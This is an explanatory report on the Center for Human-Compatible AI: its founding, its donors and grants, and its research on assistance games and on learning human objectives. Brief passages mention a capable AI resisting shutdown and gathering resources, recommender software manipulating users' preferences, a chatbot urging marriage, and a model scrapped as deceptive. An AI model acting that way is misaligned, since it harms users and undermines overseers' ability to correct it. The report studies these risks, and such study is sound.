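# The Center for Human-Compatible AI and Its Research on Assistance Games

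## The problem the center was set up to study, and how a university center works

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, with branches at Cornell and the University of Michigan. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded it in August 2016. CHAI's stated goal is to turn AI research as a whole toward "provably beneficial systems", meaning machines whose designers can show mathematically that people are better off for having them. By September 2020, the center had nine faculty investigators, about 25 PhD students and a staff of five (Russell, *Progress Report*, 2020). It is still active and invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

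CHAI became the main academic home of the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a human and a machine share one payoff, the human's, and only the human starts out knowing what it is. Professors who needed publications and students who needed jobs developed the idea, and donors paid for most of the work. One hypothesis is that academic incentives favored small, clean models with provable results over messier work on the AI systems that companies were building. Two other explanations are possible. Russell published on inferring goals from behavior in 1998, eighteen years before the center opened, so he may simply have continued work he already believed in. The robotics labs that joined CHAI also had their own reasons to study machines that help people. Dates, reviews and publication lists can help separate these explanations, though probably not in every case.

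### The standard model and how it fails

In AI, an *agent* is anything that perceives and acts, such as a chess program, a thermostat or a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes what he calls the standard model, which the field has used to build agents since it began in the 1940s and 1950s. People write down an objective, and the machine works out which actions should achieve it. A route planner, for instance, gets a destination and the length of each road, and finds the shortest path. Like AI researchers, control theorists who minimize cost functions and economists who maximize welfare assume that somebody can state the objective.

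Russell's example of failure is the software that picks posts for a social media feed. The company would like its users to see things they value, but nobody can write that down as a formula, so engineers have the software maximize something they can count, such as clickthrough, the share of posts that users click on. The software can get more clicks by showing people what they already like or by changing what they like. It is easier to get clicks from users with predictable tastes, and software that learns over a long run of interactions can find sequences of posts that make users more predictable, which the objective does not penalize.

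The evidence that this has happened is weaker than the argument that it could. Russell's source for the manipulation is a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote, and he writes only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and the CHAI staff blamed such systems for a movement toward extremes without that qualification. The example does not depend on this social claim, because the objective the engineers wrote does nothing to stop the software from changing users' tastes.

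Greater capability makes the fault worse, because a better optimizer finds more unintended ways to score well. Russell also expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to gather resources and resist interference, since it can't achieve its objective if someone switches it off. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traces the mistake to defining intelligence as achieving one's own objectives. That definition is reasonable for people, but machines ought to achieve our objectives, which are in our heads.

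### Three principles, and a regret about a word

Russell set out his alternative as three principles in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only aim should be to realize human preferences, and it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. The ultimate source of evidence about them is what people do.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean a person's ranking of whole futures, including gambles between futures, and not just their tastes. He also uses "behavior" broadly, to include choices, commands, requests, permissions, failures to act, and even the objects and institutions that people have built. The standard model is a special case that applies to tasks such as chess, where people can state the objective in full. Theorists still start from these principles, as in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

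Assistance games address misspecified objectives, but there is at least one other way for an AI system to end up with a wrong objective. Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, pointed out that companies train large language models to imitate people. Because people have goals, a good imitator may acquire those goals and pursue them as its own. His example was the chatbot that tries to persuade a user to marry it. Russell did not claim that assistance games prevent systems from acquiring goals through imitation.

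In early October 2026 Russell put the point about uncertainty more bluntly. OpenAI had just scrapped the model it planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, and Russell discussed the decision in an interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he said that perfect alignment, in which machines know exactly what people want and help them get it, is unattainable. He added that he had first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, partly because people imagine that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run.

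All of this is consistent with assistance games. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier statement that a machine may go on learning about human preferences but "will never achieve complete certainty". This uncertainty is also compatible with the word "provably". The basic theorem that Russell cites is that, under certain assumptions about the machine's starting beliefs, a machine that solves an assistance game has non-negative value to people. This means that people are no worse off on average, which can be true even if the machine never finds out exactly what anyone wants.

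### The vocabulary, in one kitchen

Suppose a household robot cleans the kitchen every evening. It can do a quick job in ten minutes, leaving things roughly stacked, or a thorough one in forty. The robot does not know whether the owner prefers speed or tidiness.

A *reward function* gives each situation or action a number that says how good it is. Here there are two candidates, one for each kind of owner, with invented numbers:

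| | Owner prefers speed | Owner prefers tidiness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick clear | 10 | 0 |
| Thorough clean | 2 | 8 |

Researchers usually write θ, the *reward parameter*, for the unknown quantity that picks out the right column.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is the usual model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states (the kitchen is dirty, half done, clean), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward function $R$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on the history before them. The agent looks for a *policy*, a rule that picks an action in every state, with the highest expected total

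$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. The agent in an MDP always sees which state it is in.

The robot's *prior* is its belief before any evidence arrives. Suppose it gives speed 60% and tidiness 40%. The quick clear then has an expected reward of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$, and the thorough clean has $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$, so the robot does the quick clear. It would do the same if it had been given a known reward function with the values 6 and 4.4. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell note in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) that, more generally, an agent in an MDP without further evidence about the reward can replace its uncertainty with the average reward and behave identically.

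It starts to matter when the robot can learn. Suppose that before dinner an owner who prefers tidiness straightens the cups on the shelf three evenings in four, and an owner who prefers speed does so one evening in four. Tonight the owner straightens them. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how well it predicted what happened, and the result is the *posterior* belief:

$$P(\text{tidiness} \mid \text{cups}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.75}{0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.6 \times 0.25} = \frac{2}{3}$$

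The thorough clean is now worth 6 and the quick clear about 3.3, so the robot changes its plan. Over all evenings, with and without the cups, a robot that watches before it chooses can expect 7.2, while one that does not can expect 6. A robot with the averaged reward function never gets the extra 1.2, because the cups have no bearing on its objective. Russell argues more generally in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that averaging is valid only if no further evidence about the objective can arrive. He says the main difference between the standard model and his own is that, in his, information about preferences flows from people to the machine while it is running.

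The prior also limits what the robot can learn. If the owner cares mostly about quiet, the robot will never learn this by watching, because its prior gave that possibility a probability of zero and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. Researchers call this kind of error in the built-in assumptions *misspecification*.

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see everything relevant about the state. The kitchen is a POMDP if the owner's preference is a hidden part of the state and the cups are an observation. A POMDP policy specifies an action for each belief the robot might hold. Under such a policy, the robot can act partly to gain information, for example by asking the owner or waiting until after dinner. Finding a policy takes more computation than in an ordinary MDP, because even with only two kinds of owner there are infinitely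 many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1, and a real household has far more than two possibilities.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from behavior and finds rewards that would explain it, whereas reinforcement learning starts from rewards and finds behavior. If the owner spends a free evening scrubbing the kitchen, a preference for tidiness explains that better than a preference for speed. The inference is only as good as the assumed link between what people want and what they do. Russell gives the example of a chess player who blunders and loses. An observer who assumes perfect play has to conclude that the player wanted to lose. IRL also assumes that the person acts as though the robot were not there, while in an assistance game the owner can straighten the cups slowly and in plain view to teach the robot. The formal version of that game, which its inventors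 called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, builds on all of these ideas.

### Labs, money, conferences and jobs

Academic computer science is organized mainly into labs, each led by a *principal investigator* (PI), normally a professor, who raises money, sets the broad direction and advises PhD students. A PhD student in the United States typically stays for five or six years, on a stipend that often comes from the PI's funds, and does most of the hands-on work of writing proofs, code and first drafts and running experiments. Students depend on their adviser for money, guidance and letters of recommendation, and produce the papers that the adviser needs.

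A center such as CHAI supplements professors' labs rather than replacing them. When Russell reported a record six new PhD students in the fall of 2020, he described them as joining CHAI to study with him and Dragan, who works on how robots interact with people. Hadfield-Menell, the first author of CHAI's founding papers, had three advisers: Russell, Dragan and Abbeel, a specialist in robot learning. A student with three advisers benefits from choosing problems that interest all of them.

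Labs get their money mainly from government grants and gifts. For a government grant, the PI writes a proposal for a particular project, other scientists review it, and the agency pays for that work over a fixed period and expects reports. A gift usually comes with few promised results or none, so a PI can spend it on an extra student or a change of direction without asking anyone, though a disappointed donor may not give again. Foundations often call their awards "grants" even when the university books them as gifts. CHAI's main support, beginning with its founding grant, came from donors, so its core program did not need a government review panel's approval. If conventional academic pressures shaped the research, they probably did so more through publishing and hiring than through funding.

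Computer scientists publish mainly at conferences. Authors submit a complete paper by a deadline, a few researchers in the same area score it, and the organizers of a selective conference accept a minority of submissions. The large machine-learning conferences of the late 2010s allowed about eight pages of main text, with longer proofs and extra experiments in an appendix that reviewers could skip. This format suits a paper with one contribution that a reviewer can check in a few hours, such as a theorem, a faster algorithm, or a user study. An open-ended argument about machines that nobody has built yet is much harder to score. Review can also change the form of an idea. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, had conjectured a result about cooperation between programs that can inspect one another, but found it difficult to state with the rigor that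 reviewers require. Andrew Critch worked out a formal version at the institute and took it through peer review while at CHAI.

Russell explained that CHAI sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream venues, such as NeurIPS and ICML in machine learning and HRI in human-robot interaction, because it wanted the new model to become normal across AI rather than stay inside a small safety community. But researchers who needed good résumés would have chosen much the same venues, so the publication list alone cannot show which motive explains the choice.

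For a student who wants a faculty job, that list makes up most of the case for hiring them. A hiring committee reads letters from senior researchers, a research plan, and the candidate's papers or at least their titles, then invites a few finalists to interview and give a *job talk* to the department. Most of the audience works in other areas, so the committee relies on signals that non-specialists can understand, such as conference names and citation counts. One common measure is the h-index, the largest number *h* for which a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

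CHAI used these measures itself. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and the staff listed figures for former students. Dorsa Sadigh, by then a professor at Stanford, had 62 publications, 1,201 citations and an h-index of 17. Rohin Shah, who was leaving for the company DeepMind, had 7 publications, 72 citations and an h-index of 4. Russell and the staff added that Shah's figures left out more than 100 issues of a newsletter on alignment research with over 1,700 subscribers, which faculty hiring committees have no standard way to measure.

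## How the center was founded and who paid for it

Russell had outlined the idea of assistance games in a grant proposal, and he and his colleagues had released the first paper on it, before Berkeley announced CHAI on August 29, 2016. The idea therefore didn't originate with the center's funding, although that funding could shape its later development.

### From inverse reinforcement learning to a center

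Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a short conference paper in 1998. Two years later he and Andrew Ng, then a Berkeley PhD student, published algorithms for it. They also showed that the problem is hard because many reward functions fit the same behavior. Even a function that assigns zero to every situation fits, since it makes no action better or worse than another. Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring reward functions under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin. They presented IRL as a way to model how animals and people behave and to let machines learn a task from an expert, and did not connect it with dangerous AI.

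Russell made that connection in public around 2014. In May of that year, he wrote a newspaper article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, warning that success in creating AI could be the last big event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. That same year, Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and Russell joined its scientific advisory board. *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists 19 of his talks and panels on the subject between November 2015 and June 2016, for audiences that included the World Economic Forum, physicists at CERN and the US National Intelligence Council.

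FLI also gave Russell his first substantial money for this work, a grant of $342,727 from a program it launched in 2015. His abstract for the grant describes "proposed research" and already contains the main idea. The project would develop a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension" of IRL, in which the human and the machine could have different actions available to them. The proposal was broader than the resulting model. Russell also wanted to know how much people stand to lose as a misaligned machine becomes more capable, and how a machine should allow for the limits of human thinking. For example, a machine should not conclude from the lack of a cure for cancer that people do not mind the disease.

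In the spring of 2016 Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course at Berkeley called "Human-Compatible AI". According to Kumar, about 20 PhD students from several disciplines and five undergraduates took part, and the group kept meeting weekly afterwards. The center took its name, and probably some of its first members, from this course.

On June 9, 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan posted the preprint of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which turned the outline into a two-player game. FLI counted the paper among the results of its grant. Conn (2016) reported in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* that when the center opened, Russell told FLI that FLI's money had paid for the earlier work. Conn also described the paper as published "this month", meaning August, the month of the launch, but the preprint had been posted 81 days before Berkeley announced the center.

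The off-switch game comes from the same period. Kumar described its main result on September 30, 2016, a month after the launch, and Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* dates the preprint to November 24. The center's founding grant could have paid for at most the last three months of work before the preprint.

The center's main donor may have helped pay for the first model a year before it funded the center. The donor and Elon Musk both gave money to the FLI grant program that supported Russell's project, though Russell had written the proposal himself.

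### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, advises Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, on where to give their money. Its staff had discussed a grant with Russell several times. After the staff made the risks of advanced AI a major priority for 2016, they began more concrete talks with him about a center at Berkeley. They settled on a grant of $5,555,550 over five years.

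The grant announcement named seven professors besides Russell. Abbeel, Dragan and Tom Griffiths were at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. All were computer scientists except Griffiths, a cognitive scientist. Dragan was the only assistant professor, a rank that normally comes before tenure in the United States, so her career depended more on her publications than the others' did. At least some of them had other commitments. TerraSwarm's *PI Pieter Abeel Co-Principal Investigator for New Center for Human-Compatible Aritificial Intelligence* (2016) shows that Abbeel was also helping to lead a project at TerraSwarm, a research center for networked sensors and devices.

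Open Philanthropy listed four topics that the center "may focus on":

- learning human values through IRL and similar methods from several kinds of evidence, such as text and video
- objectives that involve terms like "health" and "death", which nobody can fully define and a machine can only partly observe
- the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and have limited powers of computation
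- conceptual questions, such as what an ideal value system would look like, how to make tradeoffs among people, and whether values stay stable over long periods.

The assistance game is not on this list by name, although the preprint was already public. Theorems are not on it either, but Russell said at the launch that keeping AI systems under human control would take formal proofs as well as good intentions. The second and third topics are among the messiest in research on human values, and a center that worked only on small, solvable games would have neglected much of the list.

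Most of the reasons the funder's staff published were about building a field. They expected a center to make it easier for curious researchers to learn about AI safety and perhaps move into it, and to let those already working on it spend more time on it. They also hoped a well-funded center at a major university would give the subject a secure place within machine learning and AI. They had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and their impression was that successful efforts very commonly included paying for new centers.

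The other reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he was more focused on the risks they cared about than any comparably senior, mainstream academic they knew of, and they considered him a good communicator with a good reputation. Open Philanthropy later recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm to help promote his book *Human Compatible*.

These are reasons to fund a person and an institution, and they would hold even if assistance games did not work. The announcement may not include everything the funder thought, since Berkeley staff reviewed it before publication and funders rarely express doubts in such documents.

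### What the money could buy

Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and would later grow to roughly $7 million a year. Spread evenly, the founding grant came to $1.11 million a year, which is 56% to 74% of his first-year estimate and 16% of the later one.

Russell had other funding, but he had already committed most of it or soon would. Open Philanthropy counted about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Russell did not plan to announce a center without substantial new funding, so Open Philanthropy's grant was probably decisive in creating CHAI, although the model did not depend on it.

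Accounts from the time differ on whether this earlier money funded the center. TerraSwarm counted the Leverhulme and FLI grants as funding for the center's research, and Conn named FLI and DARPA as funders. Open Philanthropy instead described the money from all three sources as support for Russell and his students. The distinction may have made little practical difference, because his students were also the center's students.

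Russell had also applied for an Expedition grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, which would have been worth roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy's staff decided not to wait for the result because it would not come until well into 2017 and the competition was strong. The application seems to have failed. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) still described the center as supported by "gifts from independent donors".

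Winning the NSF grant might have affected the research as well as the budget. It would have brought in $700,000 to $1 million a year, nearly as much as the private funding, and would have subjected the program to government review.

### A forecast at even odds

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, its staff began in early 2016 to assign numerical probabilities to events relevant to their decisions, so that they could check their judgment later. Muehlhauser (2016) explained in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that grantmaking depends on uncertain, subjective judgments, including about what would happen without a grant.

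The funder's staff recorded a 50% chance that, after two years, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The spending target was modest, since Russell's range for the first year alone went up to $2 million.

The funder has not published the outcome. Open Philanthropy reviewed its forecasting record in June 2022 and gave statistics for its forecasts as a group. It warned that the person who made a forecast usually scored it too, and that the scored forecasts were not necessarily representative.

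The part of the forecast about reputation probably came true. By August 2018 both founding papers had appeared at leading AI conferences, and the funder went on to make several more grants to the center, which would be odd if all its advisers thought poorly of the work. The part about spending is more doubtful. To reach $2 million a year, CHAI needed about $890,000 a year on top of an even share of the founding grant. The Leverhulme money, what remained of the FLI and DARPA grants, and some extra support in July 2017 may not have added up to that, though CHAI could still have reached $2 million by spending the founding grant faster.

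### What BERI was for

The extra support in July 2017 went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit separate from the university. Open Philanthropy says BERI provides services and support to university research groups whose work could reduce existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. Critch co-founded BERI. According to Timelines, he took leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to help launch both CHAI and BERI, and in March 2018 he became CHAI's first research scientist.

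A university can pay for almost anything a center needs, but it is often slow. To hire an engineer, a professor typically has to get approval for a position, fit the job into the university's pay grades, advertise it, and wait for the personnel office. A large order of computers has to go through the purchasing office, which may require competing bids. These rules make sense for permanent jobs and public money, but they are awkward for a lab that needs a programmer for six months or wants an intern to start in three weeks.

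BERI does not have to follow the university's rules, so it can use a donor's money to employ an engineer who works with a CHAI team, or to buy hardware and pay stipends directly. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI, temporarily or permanently. Professors and students had convinced Open Philanthropy's staff that the center could make more progress with more engineering help.

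This kind of help could change which projects were practical. A PhD student who needs publications can't easily spend a year on code for other people to use, but an engineer on BERI's payroll is under less pressure to publish. A later BERI grant paid for a computing cluster, and another paid for interns, who could try out research without first getting into a PhD program.

### The later grants

CHAI's second-largest group of donors gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A changing group of independent assessors reviews applications to the fund, which then recommends grants to its donors. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, also gave to CHAI's collaboration with BERI.

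| Date | Source | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $250,000 | Machine-learning engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $200,000 | Research by students and postdocs, over two years |
| November 2019 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $705,000 | One year of researchers on BERI's payroll and two years of support for CHAI |
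| Late 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | CHAI | $779,000 | General support |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $11,955,246 | Renewal for five years |
| Early 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | Critch at CHAI | $898,000 | General support |
| Late 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $498,000 | Collaboration with CHAI |
| February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,126,160 | Computing cluster and a part-time administrator |
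| After February 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns, over two years |
| Late 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $168,000 | Collaboration with CHAI |
| Early 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | BERI | $631,000 | Collaboration with CHAI |

The 2021 renewal is by far the largest item. The award date comes from *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, a notice from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The renewal provided $2.4 million a year, more than twice the annual amount of the founding grant but only about a third of the $7 million Russell had hoped to spend. Its stated purpose was to expand research and student training related to the risks of advanced AI.

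The renewal was originally $11,355,246, exactly $600,000 less than the present figure. The older figure fits EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, which put the funder's support for CHAI at over $17.1 million as of June 2022. The founding grant, the $200,000 from 2019 and the original renewal add up to $17.11 million; with the present figure, the total would be $17.71 million. Open Philanthropy dates the change to April 2024 but gives no reason for it. The increase may reflect an additional payment to the center, but no public source confirms this.

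Government money played a small part in the center's own budget. In October 2022, six years after opening, CHAI held what Russell called its first government-funded workshop, an NSF event on provably safe and beneficial AI. It brought 51 people to Berkeley for a weekend to draft a research agenda for AI systems that engineers can verify are safe. Some government money surely reached CHAI's researchers in other ways, such as student fellowships and the professors' own lab grants, which are not listed as grants to the center.

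### Depending on one donor

Open Philanthropy's known grants to CHAI, including those to BERI for work with CHAI but excluding the July 2017 support, come to $20.3 million. SFF's donors gave about $3 million, and the EA Forum lists just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations from many people. Russell's phrase "independent donors" is accurate, but Open Philanthropy supplied about 87% of this money, or about 80% if the FLI, DARPA and Leverhulme grants are included. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* also includes CHAI, but that charity's donors would have had to give millions to change these shares much.

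The funder's public terms gave Russell a lot of freedom. They suggested research topics but didn't require him to prove a particular theorem, publish a set number of papers or choose a particular conference. Some later grants were for specific purchases, such as engineers' time or computers, but the researchers could decide how to use them.

The funder had more influence through its choice of whom to fund. Its staff picked Russell partly because he already worried about the same risks, so they had little need to direct his research. The funders and researchers also had professional ties. Daniel Dewey, who investigated the 2019 grants for Open Philanthropy, had written a research agenda for safe AI with Russell and Tegmark in 2015. Russell advised FLI, which funded him. Critch worked at CHAI, co-founded BERI, and set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Tallinn's support. BERI provided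 the fund's first $2 million or so, which had also come from Tallinn. The independent assessors offer some protection against favoritism, but people who know one another and share a view of the problem can easily end up favoring the same research, even without instructions.

Depending on Open Philanthropy also made it harder for the center to plan. In 2016 Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the center substantial money soon, and its staff thought long-term support would help Russell recruit. Five years is long for a grant, but a PhD student who arrives two years into it still needs support for two or three years after it ends. Open Philanthropy renewed its funding in 2021, about seven months before the first five years were up, so CHAI did not face this problem when the first grant ended.

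The same problem has now come back. The five-year renewal ended in January 2026 if counted from the award date, or by August if it began when the founding grant ran out. CHAI may be operating partly on unspent money, since universities often let a center use a gift after its planned end. There is no public announcement of a second renewal or account of who has paid for the center since early 2026.

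The available information does not point to a new donor of similar size. The last Survival and Flourishing Fund award that names CHAI dates from the first half of 2023. In the fund's 2026 round, which totaled $63.64 million, UC Berkeley received money for a healthcare project and a workshop, and BERI received money for its work with a different Berkeley center. CHAI asks for donations on its website, and the latest annual report in the site's menu covers the year to May 2023.

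The main funder is still interested in the people involved. In February 2025 it recommended $775,000 for Dragan's InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and it supported the same work through a grant to BERI. The money was for her lab rather than for CHAI. InterACT studies how AI agents can work with and around people, and because it has its own research program, it can attract such funding whether or not the center does.

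## What the robotics and human-interaction labs contributed

### A layer over existing labs

Most of the people who did CHAI's research belonged to labs that would have existed without it. Besides the investigators and staff, Russell counted 18 affiliated professors and about 30 graduate students and postdocs in September 2020. The Berkeley group worked inside the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), an umbrella for the university's AI groups, and shared its 14,000-square-foot space. The two organizations also shared people. Dragan helped found BAIR, several CHAI investigators sat on the committee that picks BAIR's PhD students, and CHAI's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, also ran BAIR's outreach.

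A single paper could count as the work of both a lab and the center. Dragan's group carried out an experiment with Rice University, and CHAI presented it as the work of its "co-PI" in *Anca Dragan Publishes “Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction”* (2017). The National Science Foundation, the Air Force, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the experiment.

Dragan's InterACT Lab writes algorithms that let robots coordinate with people, and Abbeel's group teaches robots physical skills, often from human demonstrations. According to CHAI's *Our People*, Abbeel's algorithms have flown helicopters through stunts that only exceptional pilots can perform, and his group built the first robot that could reliably pick up and fold crumpled laundry. Griffiths studies human thinking by comparing what people do with the best solution to the problem they face. He moved from Berkeley to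 Princeton but remained an investigator, and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo also became one. The professors in the Cornell and Michigan branches mostly worked on logic, game theory, markets and reinforcement learning.

Hadfield-Menell and his three advisers, two of whom ran robotics labs, wrote both founding papers, on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) and the off-switch game. CHAI's students later tried to put a more realistic model of a person into the CIRL game. Dragan and Griffiths guided the lead student, Jaime Fisac, who worked with Hadfield-Menell and Vael Gates, a student of Griffiths.

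Research on human-robot interaction already treated the person and the robot as two agents who affect each other. A factory robot may only need to avoid people, but a robot that hands someone a cup has to guess what that person wants and how they will react. In 2015, a year before the CIRL paper, Shervin Javdani and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon modeled a robot that helps a user steer toward a goal the robot can't observe, treating the goal as a hidden part of a POMDP. The labs also contributed small physical tasks that researchers could run in an afternoon, and experience in testing machines on volunteers. Their most important contribution was a mathematical model of how people choose.

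### The Boltzmann-rational model

To infer what people want from what they do, a machine needs an assumption that connects the two. Perfect rationality is a bad choice, because a single slip would then rule out the owner's true preference for good. The usual alternative is the *Boltzmann-rational* model, named after a formula of the same form in physics:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}$$

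Here $Q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ to the person, including the gains they can expect afterwards, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best action.

Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot can press one of two buttons, "quick" or "thorough". For an owner who prefers speed, the quick job is worth 10 and the thorough one 2. With β = 0.1, the chance that this owner presses "quick" is

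$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{0.2}} \approx 0.69$$

With β = 1 it is $e^{10}/(e^{10}+e^{2})$, or about 0.9997, so the owner presses the wrong button about once in 3,000 evenings.

The robot uses the same formula in reverse. As before, it starts out 60% confident that the owner prefers speed, and the two jobs differ in value by 8 for either kind of owner.

| β | Chance that an owner who prefers speed presses "quick" | Robot's confidence in speed after seeing "quick" |
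|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

β also determines how much the robot learns from each of the owner's actions. If a tidy owner accidentally presses the wrong button and the robot assumes β = 1, it becomes almost certain of the wrong preference. The owner would then have to press the correct button twice before the robot concluded that the owner prefers tidiness.

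*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the Boltzmann model to the psychologist Duncan Luce's axiom of choice. Luce's rule gives each option a positive score for desirability, and the chance of choosing an option is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The Boltzmann model is the case where the score is an exponential function of the reward. Cognitive scientists used the model to describe how people guess one another's goals, and roboticists adopted it for learning from demonstrations, so it was standard in both fields before CHAI opened.

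Russell objected in 2020 that the formula doesn't account for people being more accurate when decisions are easy. It predicts fewer errors when one option is much more valuable than the other. But a chess player can miss a winning move because it is hard to find, even when it is worth far more than the alternatives. For a given β and the same option values, the formula predicts the same error rate whether the better option is obvious or takes an hour to work out.

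### Learning an objective from a push

If a robot arm carries a mug to the table too high, someone might push the arm down. Many robots that work near people give way like a spring and go back to their planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

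From the robot's side, their setup closely resembles an assistance game. The hidden θ is a list of weights on features such as the mug's height, and the reward is the weighted sum of those features minus a penalty for the person's effort. Pushes follow the Boltzmann formula with β fixed at 1, so the more a push improves the motion, the more likely it is.

This makes the robot's problem a POMDP, and solving it exactly in real time was out of reach for an arm with seven joints. The researchers simplified it. Their robot keeps a single best guess, $\hat\theta$, instead of a full belief. It plans as though it will learn θ a moment later, so it never acts just to find something out. When someone pushes, the robot bends the rest of its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person wanted. It then updates its guess:

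$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,[\Phi(\text{wanted path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})]$$

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how far one push can move the robot's guess. If the person wants a path that stays closer to the table, the robot increases the weight on closeness and immediately replans the rest of the motion.

These shortcuts removed much of what separates an assistance game from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot never asks a question or tries something to see how the person reacts. The modeled person chooses each push as if the robot already knew θ, and so has no reason to teach the robot.

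Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on ten people from the Berkeley community, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup along a 15-second path, and participants had to make it keep the cup upright, stay near the table, or avoid passing over a laptop. Everyone did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that gave way and returned to its path. Learning reduced the force people used, the time they spent pushing and the error in the motion, all with p < 0.0001. On a seven-point scale, people rated the learning robot 5.1 for how well it understood them, compared with 1.7 for the other robot, and 4.8 as a collaborator, compared with 1.8.

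Participants did not find the robot easier to predict when it learned. They rated its predictability at 4.9 without learning and 4.7 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes made the robot "fall into another mode".

The study showed that people can convey an assigned objective to a robot by pushing it, at least when the robot has been given the features they might care about. It did not test whether a robot can find out what someone privately wants. Different people may want different things from a robot with a cup, and the researchers had no independent way to measure this, so they chose the correct objective themselves. They showed participants the path it produced and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible. They also gave the robot the two relevant features in advance.

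Users' pushes were also often less precise than the method assumed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues noted that a user trying to fix one feature might disturb another. They modified the method to reduce what the robot learned from such unintended changes.

### When many options are alike

Critics of Luce's rule had pointed out by 1960 that it goes wrong when some options are nearly identical. If there are two equally good routes around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 50%. If there are two more routes on the right, almost the same as the existing one there, the model gives each of the four routes 25%. The probability of going left falls by half, although the left route hasn't changed.

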